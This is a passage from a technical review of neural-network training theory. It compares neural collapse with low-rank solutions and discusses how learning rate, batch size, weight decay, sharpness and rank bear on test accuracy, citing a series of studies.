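The difference in measures matters because a low-rank solution can have non-zero singular values of similar size. In the strongly regular graph solution for ten classes, the class averages in the middle layers have rank five. With the non-zero entries scaled to 1, one singular value is $\sqrt 8$ and the other four non-zero ones are $\sqrt 3$, so the condition number, the ratio of largest to smallest, is about 1.63. A bound on the condition number would therefore permit this solution, although it has only half the rank that DNC needs.

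The two results can both hold in one network. After the last ReLU, the class averages of the same solution have rank ten, with one singular value of 6, four of 4 and five of 2, so the condition number is 3. If one linear layer follows, its weight matrix must have a condition number of 3 to even out the class averages, and the last features are not neurally collapsed. If ten balanced linear layers follow instead, each has a condition number of $3^{1/10} \approx 1.12$. The features before the last of these layers would be very close to neural collapse, even though the features before the ReLU have rank five. It is unknown whether training would find such a network, since the extra layers also change which solution has the lowest loss.

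Súkeník and colleagues used only one linear layer after the last ReLU. The singular values of the class averages were uneven, so the last layer was not fully collapsed. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee for the class averages requires many linear layers. Both papers also report that the features within each class coincide.

There would be a real conflict only if stability favoured DNC over low-rank solutions in layers with ReLUs between them. Jacot and colleagues do not prove that it does, and their experiments, which used learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, do not test it. On MNIST, with a weight decay of 0.0018, their product of learning rate and weight decay, $\eta\lambda$, was 0.0000018, more than 200 times smaller than in the MNIST run of Súkeník and colleagues.

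The speed of weight decay may explain part of both patterns. Weight decay acts faster at a higher learning rate, so in a fixed number of epochs it removes more of the weak directions from layers with ReLUs between them, which lowers the rank of those layers. It also balances the linear layers more fully, which brings the last features closer to collapse. If this is the whole explanation, the downward trend in rank should disappear when runs at lower learning rates last proportionally longer, so that $\eta$ multiplied by the number of steps is the same in every run. If the trend remains, the learning rate is affecting which minimum training reaches, through gradient noise, the stability limit or both.

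## Does batch size act through noise, through stability or hardly at all?

Changing the learning rate changes the strength of gradient noise, the limit on sharpness and the speed of weight decay together. Changing the batch size does not affect the sharpness limit $2/\eta$ or the decay per step, so varying it should help to distinguish the three views.

### What each view predicts

| Change | Noise view | Stability view | Landscape view |
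|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches, same learning rate | Weaker noise, hence sharper minima and higher rank | Full-batch sharpness rises, but not beyond $2/\eta$ | Little change |
| Batch size and learning rate both four times larger | No change | Lower limit, hence flatter minima | Little change |
| Full batch | No selection by noise | The limit $2/\eta$ remains | Little change |

The second row distinguishes the noise and stability views most clearly. Raising both the learning rate and the batch size fourfold leaves η/B unchanged, but it cuts the sharpness limit to a quarter and halves SGD's stability bound, which is proportional to $\sqrt{B}/\eta$.

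Most experiments train every run for the same number of epochs, so they can show that the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$, matters without showing that noise is the reason. With $N$ training examples, $E$ epochs take $EN/B$ steps, so the training time (learning rate times number of steps) is $EN\eta/B$. In that time, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks an unused weight by a factor of about $e^{-\lambda EN\eta/B}$. At a fixed learning rate, larger batches therefore shorten training and reduce the total effect of weight decay, as well as weakening the noise. With 50,000 images, 200 epochs, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, weight decay reduces an unused weight to 2% of its initial size with batches of 128, but only to 78% with batches of 2,048.

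### Sharpness and the ratio η/B

In *Three factors influencing minima in SGD* (2017), Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed that the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, controls which minima SGD reaches. They modelled SGD as a differential equation with noise of equal strength in every direction. In this model, the long-run trade-off between deep and wide minima depends on η/B and the variance of the gradients. In their experiments, runs with the same ratio ended at similar minima, and a higher ratio gave flatter ones. This agrees with the noise view, but training time (learning rate times number of steps) could also explain it, because it is the same for runs with the same ratio and number of epochs.

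Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, tested the ratio again by measuring the trace of the Hessian weighted by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix describes how strongly the network's parameters affect its predicted probabilities. On MNIST the weighted trace is about 500 times the unweighted trace at every batch size, so the weighting hardly affects comparisons between batch sizes.

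They expected the weighted trace to grow in proportion to $B/\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.01, they raised the batch size from 32 to 512, which should have made the trace 16 times as large. In a fully connected network on MNIST it rose about 185-fold, from 388 to 71,656. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 it rose about sixfold, from 128,412 to 802,797. The trace grew in both networks, as predicted, but neither factor is close to 16. The MNIST factor is also uncertain, because the value of 388 has a standard deviation of 252 across three random seeds.

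Much of the MNIST difference probably comes from training length. Every run lasted 20 epochs, which is 37,500 steps with batches of 32 but only about 2,300 with batches of 512. In one run with batches of 32, the trace fell from 15,232 after five epochs to 190 after twenty, so stopping at epoch five would have made the minimum look 80 times sharper. With cross-entropy, the curvature keeps falling as the margins grow, so a network that takes more steps tends to look flatter whether or not noise has any effect.

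Ahmed and colleagues ran two settings with close but not identical ratios η/B: 0.00031 (B = 32, η = 0.01) and 0.00039 (B = 128, η = 0.05). On CIFAR-10 the traces were similar, at 128,412 and 148,640, even though $\sqrt{B}/\eta$ is 60% lower for the second setting. The ratio therefore predicts this pair better than the stability bound does, although the bound does not constrain minima flat enough to lie below it. Training time predicts the pair equally well.

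Their theory gives the long-run share of time that SGD spends in each of two equally deep valleys. That share depends on the shapes of the valleys but not on η/B, which cancels from the comparison in their second theorem, so the theory does not establish the proportionality either.

The stability and noise explanations also overlap. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) compares the minima that SGD and full-batch gradient descent reach at different learning rates. Raising the learning rate changed the sharpness of the minima for SGD but barely changed it for full-batch gradient descent. The paper attributes this difference to the weaker stability limit of full-batch training, which restricts only the largest eigenvalue. If so, the learning rate can act through stability and still have a much larger effect with small batches.

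### Batch size and rank

The broadest argument that batch size affects rank comes from Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from a single example is a matrix of rank at most one, so the gradient from a batch has rank at most B. They write the weight-decay penalty as $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, without the factor of ½, so each step multiplies the weights by $1-2\eta\lambda$ before subtracting the batch gradient. Over $n$ steps this gives

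$$W_T = (1-2\eta\lambda)^n\,W_{T-n} + U,$$

where $U$ is a weighted sum of $n$ batch gradients and has rank at most $nB$. The first term shrinks exponentially with $n$. If the size of the weights has settled, the weight matrix is eventually within a relative distance $\varepsilon$ of a matrix whose rank is at most

$$\frac{B\,\log(2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

Smaller batches ($B$), higher learning rates ($\eta$) and stronger weight decay ($\lambda$) all lower this limit. The limit depends on the number of examples, roughly $B/(2\eta\lambda)$, that SGD uses before weight decay erases their contribution. The argument does not depend on randomness.

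The same number, up to a constant, governs the one-way jumps to lower rank that Wang and Jacot studied. Their proof uses a streak of about $B/(\eta\lambda)$ consecutive draws from the same few columns, where $B$ is the batch size. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the number of draws unchanged, and a full batch can never produce such a streak.

The rank limit is too high to be informative about neural collapse. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005, B = 128 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, it is about 6.8 million. Galanti and colleagues call it generally loose, and they get it below the width of a layer with 10,000 neurons only by using batches of 6, strong weight decay and a relative error of at least 0.3. To tell us about collapse with ten classes, the limit would have to be below ten. Even with batches of one and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, that requires ηλ to be above 0.26, about 5,000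 times a typical value. Once the features have collapsed, so that all the examples of a class have the same features, the gradient has rank at most $K$ for any batch size.

The measurements are more informative than the bound. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and counted the singular values in each weight matrix that exceeded 0.1% of the largest. The average count fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay, as the bound suggests. They saw the same tendency in fully connected networks, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer. Without weight decay, batch size made little difference to the count.

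An appendix in the same paper makes the result less striking. In the plotted layers, the singular values split into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and the number in each group generally didn't depend on batch size. With smaller batches, the large values were larger and the small ones smaller. Batch size therefore seems to affect how far the weak directions shrink, and so how many fall below the threshold, more than how many directions the network uses.

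Weight decay could produce this pattern, because smaller batches take more steps in a fixed number of epochs. In one of the tested settings (η = 0.005, λ = 0.006, with three tenfold drops in the learning rate), decay alone shrinks an unused direction to 22% of its initial size with batches of 128. With batches of 8, it shrinks the direction by a factor of tens of billions, far below the threshold. This explanation also fits the weak effect of batch size without weight decay.

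Chen and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2023 batch-size sweep by fixing the number of steps, so every run of the same network had the same amount of weight decay. They trained VGG-16 for 100,000 steps and ResNet-18 for 1,000,000, at a learning rate of 0.02 and with four seeds per setting. The fraction of independent neurons had typically fallen at higher learning rates, but across batch sizes it showed what they call "complex shifts". One reason may be that only the learning-rate sweep changed the total weight decay. But the sweeps also differ because, at a fixed number of steps, training with larger batches makes more passes over the data.

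Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way real training samples its data. With shuffled data, if one minibatch overestimates part of the gradient, the others in the same epoch must together underestimate it. These errors nearly cancel if the weights move little during an epoch. Random cropping and flipping of the images add noise that does not cancel this way. On this account, gradient noise still has an effect, but η/B is a poor measure of its strength.

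### Where theory separates SGD from full-batch descent

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, use a formula that splits the effect of the learning rate from that of the noise. A step of gradient descent is a straight line, while gradient flow curves as the gradient changes. To first order, adding $\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$ to the loss makes gradient flow follow the path of gradient descent. Applying this to each minibatch and averaging gives the penalty

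$$\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}\|^2 = \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4B}\,\mathrm{tr}\,C(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the loss on one minibatch and $C$ is the covariance of the single-example gradients. The first term is present in full-batch training and depends only on η. It vanishes wherever the full-batch gradient is zero, so only the noise term can distinguish between minima of equal loss.

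One test of this used a network that learns to return its input unchanged, from targets with random errors. The network multiplies the input by two matrices, and any pair whose product is the identity has the same loss. In one dimension this resembles the two-weight network with label noise, and SGD again drifts to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. In 16 dimensions, with equal noise in every direction, the penalty is lowest when both matrices are orthogonal, and SGD reached nearly orthogonal matrices in 16 runs of two million steps each. Since η/B only multiplies the penalty, it changes how fast SGD drifts but not where it ends up. With weight decay and uneven noise, the weight decay and noise penalties compete, so η/B can affect where the run ends.

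Label noise makes a sharper difference to rank. *SGD vs GD* (Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, 2024) analyses a two-layer linear network by collecting all its weights in one matrix, with a row for each hidden neuron. It proves that gradient flow keeps the determinant of this matrix's Gram matrix (the matrix multiplied by its own transpose) constant. In a wide enough network with random starting weights, the determinant is not zero, so gradient flow never lowers the matrix's rank. With fresh label noise, the determinant falls exponentially to zero.

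A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show why. Let the incoming weights be $a_1, a_2$ and the outgoing weights $b_1, b_2$, with $x = 1$. A step with error $r$ multiplies $a_1b_2-a_2b_1$, the determinant of the weight matrix, by $1-\eta^2r^2$, the same factor by which $w_1^2-w_2^2$ shrinks in the two-weight network. In the limit of tiny steps, the determinant stays constant. At a finite learning rate it shrinks until the errors are gone, and label noise keeps the errors from vanishing. With η = 0.1, label noise of standard deviation 1 and one example per step, the determinant falls below 0.01% of its initial value after 1,000 steps. If each step instead averages 100 independently noisy copies of the example, about 90% remains.

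A vanishing determinant shows only that at least one singular value has gone to zero. For networks with one output and uncorrelated inputs, Varre and colleagues also derived how each singular value moves. Noise pulls the singular values towards zero and also pushes them apart, raising the larger and lowering the smaller of each pair. The model of Chen and colleagues omits this repulsion because it treats each mode as independent. Neither result covers the competition between DNC and low-rank solutions, which arises only in deeper networks.

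In diagonal linear networks, each input $x_j$ has just two weights, and the output is $\sum_j u_jv_jx_j$. The counterpart of rank is the number of non-zero products $u_jv_j$, and a solution with few of them is sparse. Each step multiplies $u_j^2-v_j^2$ by $1-z_j^2$, where $z_j$ is the learning rate times the gradient with respect to the product. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, separate two effects of these finite steps:

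- The Gain adds $-\log|1-z^2|$ at every step. It acts like a smaller initialisation, which normally favours sparse solutions. But it often builds up most on the inputs that the sparse solution needs, and that makes the sparse solution relatively costly.
- The Drift adds $\log\left|\frac{1+z}{1-z}\right|-2z$, which has the same sign as $z$. It can favour or oppose the sparse solution.

Two steps with $z = 0.5$ produce a Gain of 0.58 and a Drift of 0.20. If the second step has $z = -0.5$ instead, the Gain is the same but the Drift is zero. The Drift therefore builds up early in training, when the gradients keep their sign, and mostly cancels once training oscillates at the edge of stability. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a large learning rate can lead to a sparser or a denser solution, even without gradient noise.

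Batch size can reverse the effect of the learning rate in diagonal linear networks. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theory in which large learning rates systematically help SGD in sparse regression but harm full-batch gradient descent. If something similar holds for deep networks, we can learn little about one batch size from a learning-rate sweep at another.

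García Malaxechebarría and colleagues also proved that a differential equation can track SGD at large, fixed learning rates when the network has very many inputs, so the usual objection that such equations need tiny steps does not always apply. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs and one fresh example per step, so it does not cover changes in batch size.

### Training with little or no gradient noise

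The two runs of Garrod and Keating that ended at DNC and at the paired solution used full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness after initialisation, so only the starting weights can explain why they reached different solutions.

Real networks can also reach low-rank solutions without strong gradient noise. In 2026, Garrod and colleagues obtained such solutions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with batches of 10,000 and no weight decay. At the same learning rate, the noise scale is 78 times smaller than with batches of 128, and the number of images per class in a batch varies by only about 3%, compared with 27%. It is unclear whether smaller batches would have changed how often low-rank solutions appear.

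Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that large batches tend to lead to sharp minima and small ones to flat minima. In 2017 Elad Hoffer and colleagues attributed much of the difference in test accuracy to large-batch runs taking too few steps, and recommended training them for longer. Jonas Geiping and colleagues showed in 2021 that full-batch training could match SGD's accuracy if they added an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient. That penalty resembles the one in the formula of Arditi and colleagues. A change to the loss can therefore apparently replace whatever noise contributes to accuracy.

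### Fresh data and reused data

The effect of batch size also depends on whether training reuses its examples. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained ResNet-18 on a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and the language model GPT-2-small on web text. When every example was new, larger batches always gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. If they raised the batch size partway through a run, its loss soon followed the curve of a run that had used large batches throughout, apart from a shift in time. They describe SGD as following a noisy version of gradient descent's path. When they reused the data, larger batches gave a lower loss at first but ended with a higher test loss than smaller ones.

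Neural collapse falls under the reused-data case, because it appears after a network has seen the same training images hundreds of times. Vyas and colleagues also compared losses and outputs, and they say the simple form of their claim fails for weights. Arditi and colleagues used fresh data at every step, yet SGD still favoured some weights over others that compute the same function. Comparing outputs could miss the difference between DNC and a low-rank solution, as it could in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues.

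None of these experiments measured how often training reaches DNC at different batch sizes. Ahmed and colleagues measured curvature, Galanti and colleagues measured the rank of weight matrices, and Chen and colleagues measured the number of distinct neurons. All three omit the rank of the class averages, which would distinguish DNC from competing low-rank solutions.

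## Does the minimum reached affect test accuracy?

Two minima can differ in sharpness and still make identical predictions, and two that differ in rank may label almost every new image the same way. Whether the minimum affects test accuracy is therefore a separate question from how training settings determine which one SGD reaches. The question matters because much of the interest in flat minima and neural collapse comes from the hope that they explain why trained networks do well on new images.

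### Sharpness can change when the function does not

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised the main objection to using flatness to predict test accuracy. If we multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10, a ReLU network without biases computes the same function, because a ReLU passes positive scale factors through unchanged. But the rescaling changes the sharpness. In the two-weight network, it turns $(1,1)$, with a sharpness of 2, into $(10, \frac{1}{10})$, with a sharpness of about 100. Rescaling can make the sharpness as large as we like without changing any prediction, so high sharpness alone can't be a sign of poor test accuracy.

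The objection also limits what the stability view can explain. At a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent can settle at $(1,1)$ but not at $(10, \frac{1}{10})$, yet the two give identical results on new data. Stability affects test accuracy only if it excludes every set of weights that computes a particular function. This can happen in the two-weight network. If the target is $p$ instead of 1, the exact fits satisfy $w_1w_2 = p$, and their sharpness $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is at least $2|p|$. With learning rate η, gradient descent therefore can't settle at an exact fit if $|p|$ exceeds $1/\eta$, however we scale the weights, so the learning rate limits how steep a function the network can learn.

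Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier studies of larger linear and ReLU networks, in which SGD with a large learning rate similarly favoured functions whose output is not too sensitive to the input. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes interpreting sharpness in general through the complexity of the learned function, instead of treating flatness as good in itself.

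### Measures that ignore rescaling

The usual reply to Dinh and colleagues is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling can't affect. Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed one such measure in 2021, which they call relative flatness. It weights the curvature of a single layer by the size of that layer's weights:

$$\kappa = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle\, \mathrm{tr}\,H_{s,s'}.$$

Here $w_s$ is row $s$ of the layer's weight matrix, and $H_{s,s'}$ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. A low $\kappa$ means a flat minimum, despite the name. In the two-weight network, the last layer is the single weight $w_2$, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is $w_1^2$, so $\kappa = w_1^2w_2^2 = 1$ wherever the network fits the target 1 exactly.

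Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tested whether this measure, $\kappa$, affects accuracy by training a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded high values of $\kappa$. Validation accuracy stayed at around 60%, against about 78% without the term. In a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was about 38% with the term and 43% without it. When they removed the term partway through training, $\kappa$ on CIFAR-10 fell from about 2,210 to 1.9 and accuracy recovered.

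This shows more than a correlation, but it doesn't establish that flatness is necessary. The extra term works only while the network's predictions remain uncertain, so it conflicts with cross-entropy, which pushes them towards certainty. It may have lowered accuracy by interfering with learning in general. After removing the term, Han and colleagues also applied standard regularisation, which helped accuracy recover. They note that pushing networks towards even flatter minima does not improve accuracy much.

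The Fisher-weighted trace of Ahmed and colleagues is another such measure. Its exact version does not change under rescaling, although the diagonal estimate in their experiments is only approximately invariant. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and one run per learning rate, they found:

| Learning rate | Weighted trace | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
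| 0.01 | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

The flattest network was the least accurate. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training at the highest learning rate, and conclude that the measure of flatness predicts accuracy only when training has converged. On MNIST, flatter networks were mostly more accurate, but all accuracies were between 96.8% and 98.5%.

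As in the batch-size runs, the weighted trace mostly moved with the ordinary one, so these runs rarely show whether the correction helps. An exception came when Ahmed and colleagues compared optimisers on CIFAR-10. Adam had a lower weighted trace than SGD but a higher ordinary one, and its accuracy was lower (79.4% against 80.3%). The ordinary trace therefore ranked the two correctly, although the gap is small. Their theoretical guarantee doesn't support the correction either, because the bound as printed becomes tighter as the weighted trace grows, the opposite of what they say it shows.

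### Neural collapse and new images

Papyan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that neural collapse improves performance on new data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, pointed out that nearly all the evidence concerned the training images. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets and measured the spread of features within each class relative to the spread between classes. This ratio usually fell close to zero on the training images but stayed well above zero on the test images in every case.

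Full collapse on test images is too much to expect, because a network that mapped every new image exactly to the average of its correct class would have learned the best possible classifier, even from a training set of ten images. Collapse on the training set is a much weaker property, because a network can map every training image to its class average and still label new images at random. A network that sees each image at most once can also match the accuracy of one that fits its training set, without collapsing.

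Hui and colleagues then varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the test features were less spread out and the training features were more spread out, so the most accurate networks had the least collapsed training features. They caution that the runs stopped at a finite time, and that the spread on the training set might have vanished in all of them with longer training.

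Collapse can also make a network less useful for other tasks. Hui and colleagues merged eight CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, objects and animals, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell the groups apart. They saved copies of the network during training and retrained each copy to recognise the eight original classes. The copies with more collapsed features did worse. If all the animals are at one point in feature space, the features no longer show whether an animal is a cat or a horse.

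More recent work has separated collapse from accuracy by changing how networks are trained. In 2025, Han and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on tight, well-separated classes. The features did not collapse, and the angles between class averages moved far from the regular pattern, but validation accuracy stayed the same. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, the features began to collapse while the network was still memorising its training examples, before it could solve new ones. The relative flatness measure fell only when accuracy on new examples rose.

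Han and colleagues also proved that neural collapse makes $\kappa$ small. Suppose the last-layer weights are $c$ times the centred class averages, which have length $M$. For large $c$ and $K$ classes,

$$\kappa \lesssim c^2K^3M^4\,e^{-m}, \qquad m = cM^2\frac{K}{K-1},$$

where $m$ is the margin. With ten classes and $M = 1$, this upper limit is about 1.5 for $c = 10$ and 0.00009 for $c = 20$. The exponential comes from cross-entropy, which flattens as margins grow. A low-rank solution that labels every training image correctly would flatten in the same way as its logits grew, so this kind of flatness gives no reason to expect DNC to be more accurate than its competitors.

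### Rank and margins

Features within a class coincide in both low-rank solutions and DNC, so we can't use experiments on the spread within classes to determine which of the two does better on new images. In 2026, Garrod and colleagues plotted test accuracy against the effective rank of the average logits for 45 ResNet-20 networks with fully connected heads of various depths and widths, trained on MNIST. All had reached roughly 100% training accuracy early in their 4,000 epochs of training. Networks with lower effective rank were generally less accurate on the test set.

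Garrod and colleagues note that higher effective rank does not always go with better generalisation. Randomly initialised networks can have a high effective rank and still generalise poorly, while neurally collapsed networks generalised best of all the solutions observed, even though their rank is also low in absolute terms. Garrod and colleagues therefore attribute the poorer generalisation of low-rank solutions to their smaller margins rather than to low rank itself.

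Their explanation is that the larger logits of low-rank solutions make a network more confident and lower its training loss, but scaling up the logits does not change its predicted labels.

To estimate how much this might matter, suppose that a ten-class network labels an image by the class vector that has the largest dot product with the image's features, and that all class vectors have the same length. An image whose features point exactly along its class vector keeps its label until an error rotates them halfway to the nearest other class vector.

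| Arrangement | Angle to nearest class | Smallest error that changes the label, as a share of feature length |
|---|---|---|
| DNC (rank 9) | 96° | 75% |
| Paired classes (rank 5) | 90° | 71% |
| Circle (rank 2) | 36° | 31% |

Pairing the classes reduces the tolerance for errors only slightly, while squeezing them onto a circle more than halves it. If errors on new images are about the same size in every arrangement, only severe rank reduction should lower test accuracy much. This may be why distorting the angles in Han and colleagues' ResNet-18 had no visible effect on accuracy.

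The evidence from the 45 networks is preliminary. Garrod and colleagues varied the rank by changing the depth and width of the head, either of which could affect accuracy directly. They show only a trend line on one easy dataset, and their very large batches left little gradient noise.

### When losing directions helps

The noise view suggests instead that simpler networks are more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' learning-rate-drop experiment, networks that spent longer at the high learning rate ended with fewer independent neurons and higher test accuracy. But fewer independent neurons need not mean lower rank, and whether losing a direction helps depends on what that direction encodes.

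In the linear teacher-student model, label noise can make a mode's strength in the training data, $s$, differ from its true strength, $a$. A student that learns the mode has a squared error of $(s-a)^2$, and one that ignores it has a squared error of $a^2$. Suppose the noise adds 0.1 to the strength of each mode. For a mode with a true strength of 0.02, the error is 0.01 if the student learns it and 0.0004 if not. For a mode with a true strength of 0.15, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0225, so the student should learn the second mode but not the first.

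In the training data, these modes have strengths of 0.12 and 0.25. With $\zeta^2 = 4$, as before, a learning rate of 0.1 suppresses modes weaker than 0.2, so it removes the first mode and keeps the second. A learning rate of 0.15 raises the threshold to 0.3 and removes both, for a total error of 0.0229, slightly worse than the 0.02 from learning both. (These figures assume that surviving modes return to full strength when the learning rate later drops.) More noise therefore improves accuracy up to a point and then harms it.

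In a balanced ten-class problem, the centred labels contain nine class distinctions of equal strength, and a classifier needs all of them. A rank-two solution keeps the classes distinct but crowds them together. SGD could therefore improve accuracy by removing noisy directions within the classes or merging duplicate neurons, while a low-rank arrangement of the class averages reduces it. Both findings can hold, even in the same network, but no experiment has measured the two effects together, so their relative size is unknown.

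### A shared feature that a small learning rate misses

A large learning rate can also improve accuracy by strengthening a weak feature. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, analyse a linear predictor that does well on new data but fits its training data worse than a predictor that always outputs zero. They call this benign misfitting.

In the main numerical example, SGD learns from 100 training examples with 50,001 coordinates each. One coordinate is the shared feature, which has the value 10 in every training example. The other $d = 50{,}000$ coordinates contain irrelevant variation, with a total squared length of 50,000. The shared feature's squared value, $\gamma = 100$, is large compared with that of a typical irrelevant coordinate but makes up only 0.2% of an example's squared length. All the training targets are 1. In new examples, the shared coordinate varies randomly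 and the target is one tenth of its value.

SGD starts from zero and uses each of the $n$ examples once, in batches of one. The expected squared error on new data is

$$(1-\eta\gamma)^{2n} + \frac{d\,\eta}{\gamma(2-\eta\gamma)}\Big(1-(1-\eta\gamma)^{2n}\Big).$$

The first term of the test error comes from the part of the shared feature that SGD has not yet learned, and the second comes from the irrelevant variation it has picked up. At a learning rate of 0.0002, SGD learns 87% of the shared feature and the test error is about 0.07, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. At 0.00001, it learns about 10% and the test error is about 0.82. More passes at the lower rate would bring SGD close to the exact fit to the training data with the smallest weights, which has a test error of about 0.70.

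The training error at the higher rate is about 24, again compared with 1 for predicting zero. Each update stores the irrelevant variation of its training example in the weights. The update overshoots its target on that example about ninefold because the example matches the stored variation completely, whereas a new example has almost none of it. If SGD reuses the examples, the overshoot grows, because the learning rate is five times the stability limit for a repeated example. In Ranade and Sahai's simulation, the error on new data rose again in the second and third passes.

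The exact result assumes a linear predictor with squared error, noise-free training targets, an identical shared feature in every example, and irrelevant parts that are exactly perpendicular and equal in length. The training-set size must also fall within a certain range, here roughly 5 to 500 examples. Ranade and Sahai report that the same mechanism still appears in a companion paper, where the training and test data come from the same Gaussian distribution.

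Whether a large learning rate helps a weak feature depends on how consistently the examples pull that feature in the same direction. This is why the result above seems to contradict the model of Chen and colleagues, in which a large learning rate suppresses weak modes. In their model the gradient noise acts on the weak mode itself, whereas here every example pulls the shared feature in the same direction and the irrelevant variation builds up in other directions.

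The example is less informative about the choice between minima, because the point SGD reaches is not a minimum of the training loss. Neural collapse develops over hundreds of passes through the data, and at this learning rate the linear predictor is already getting worse in the second pass.
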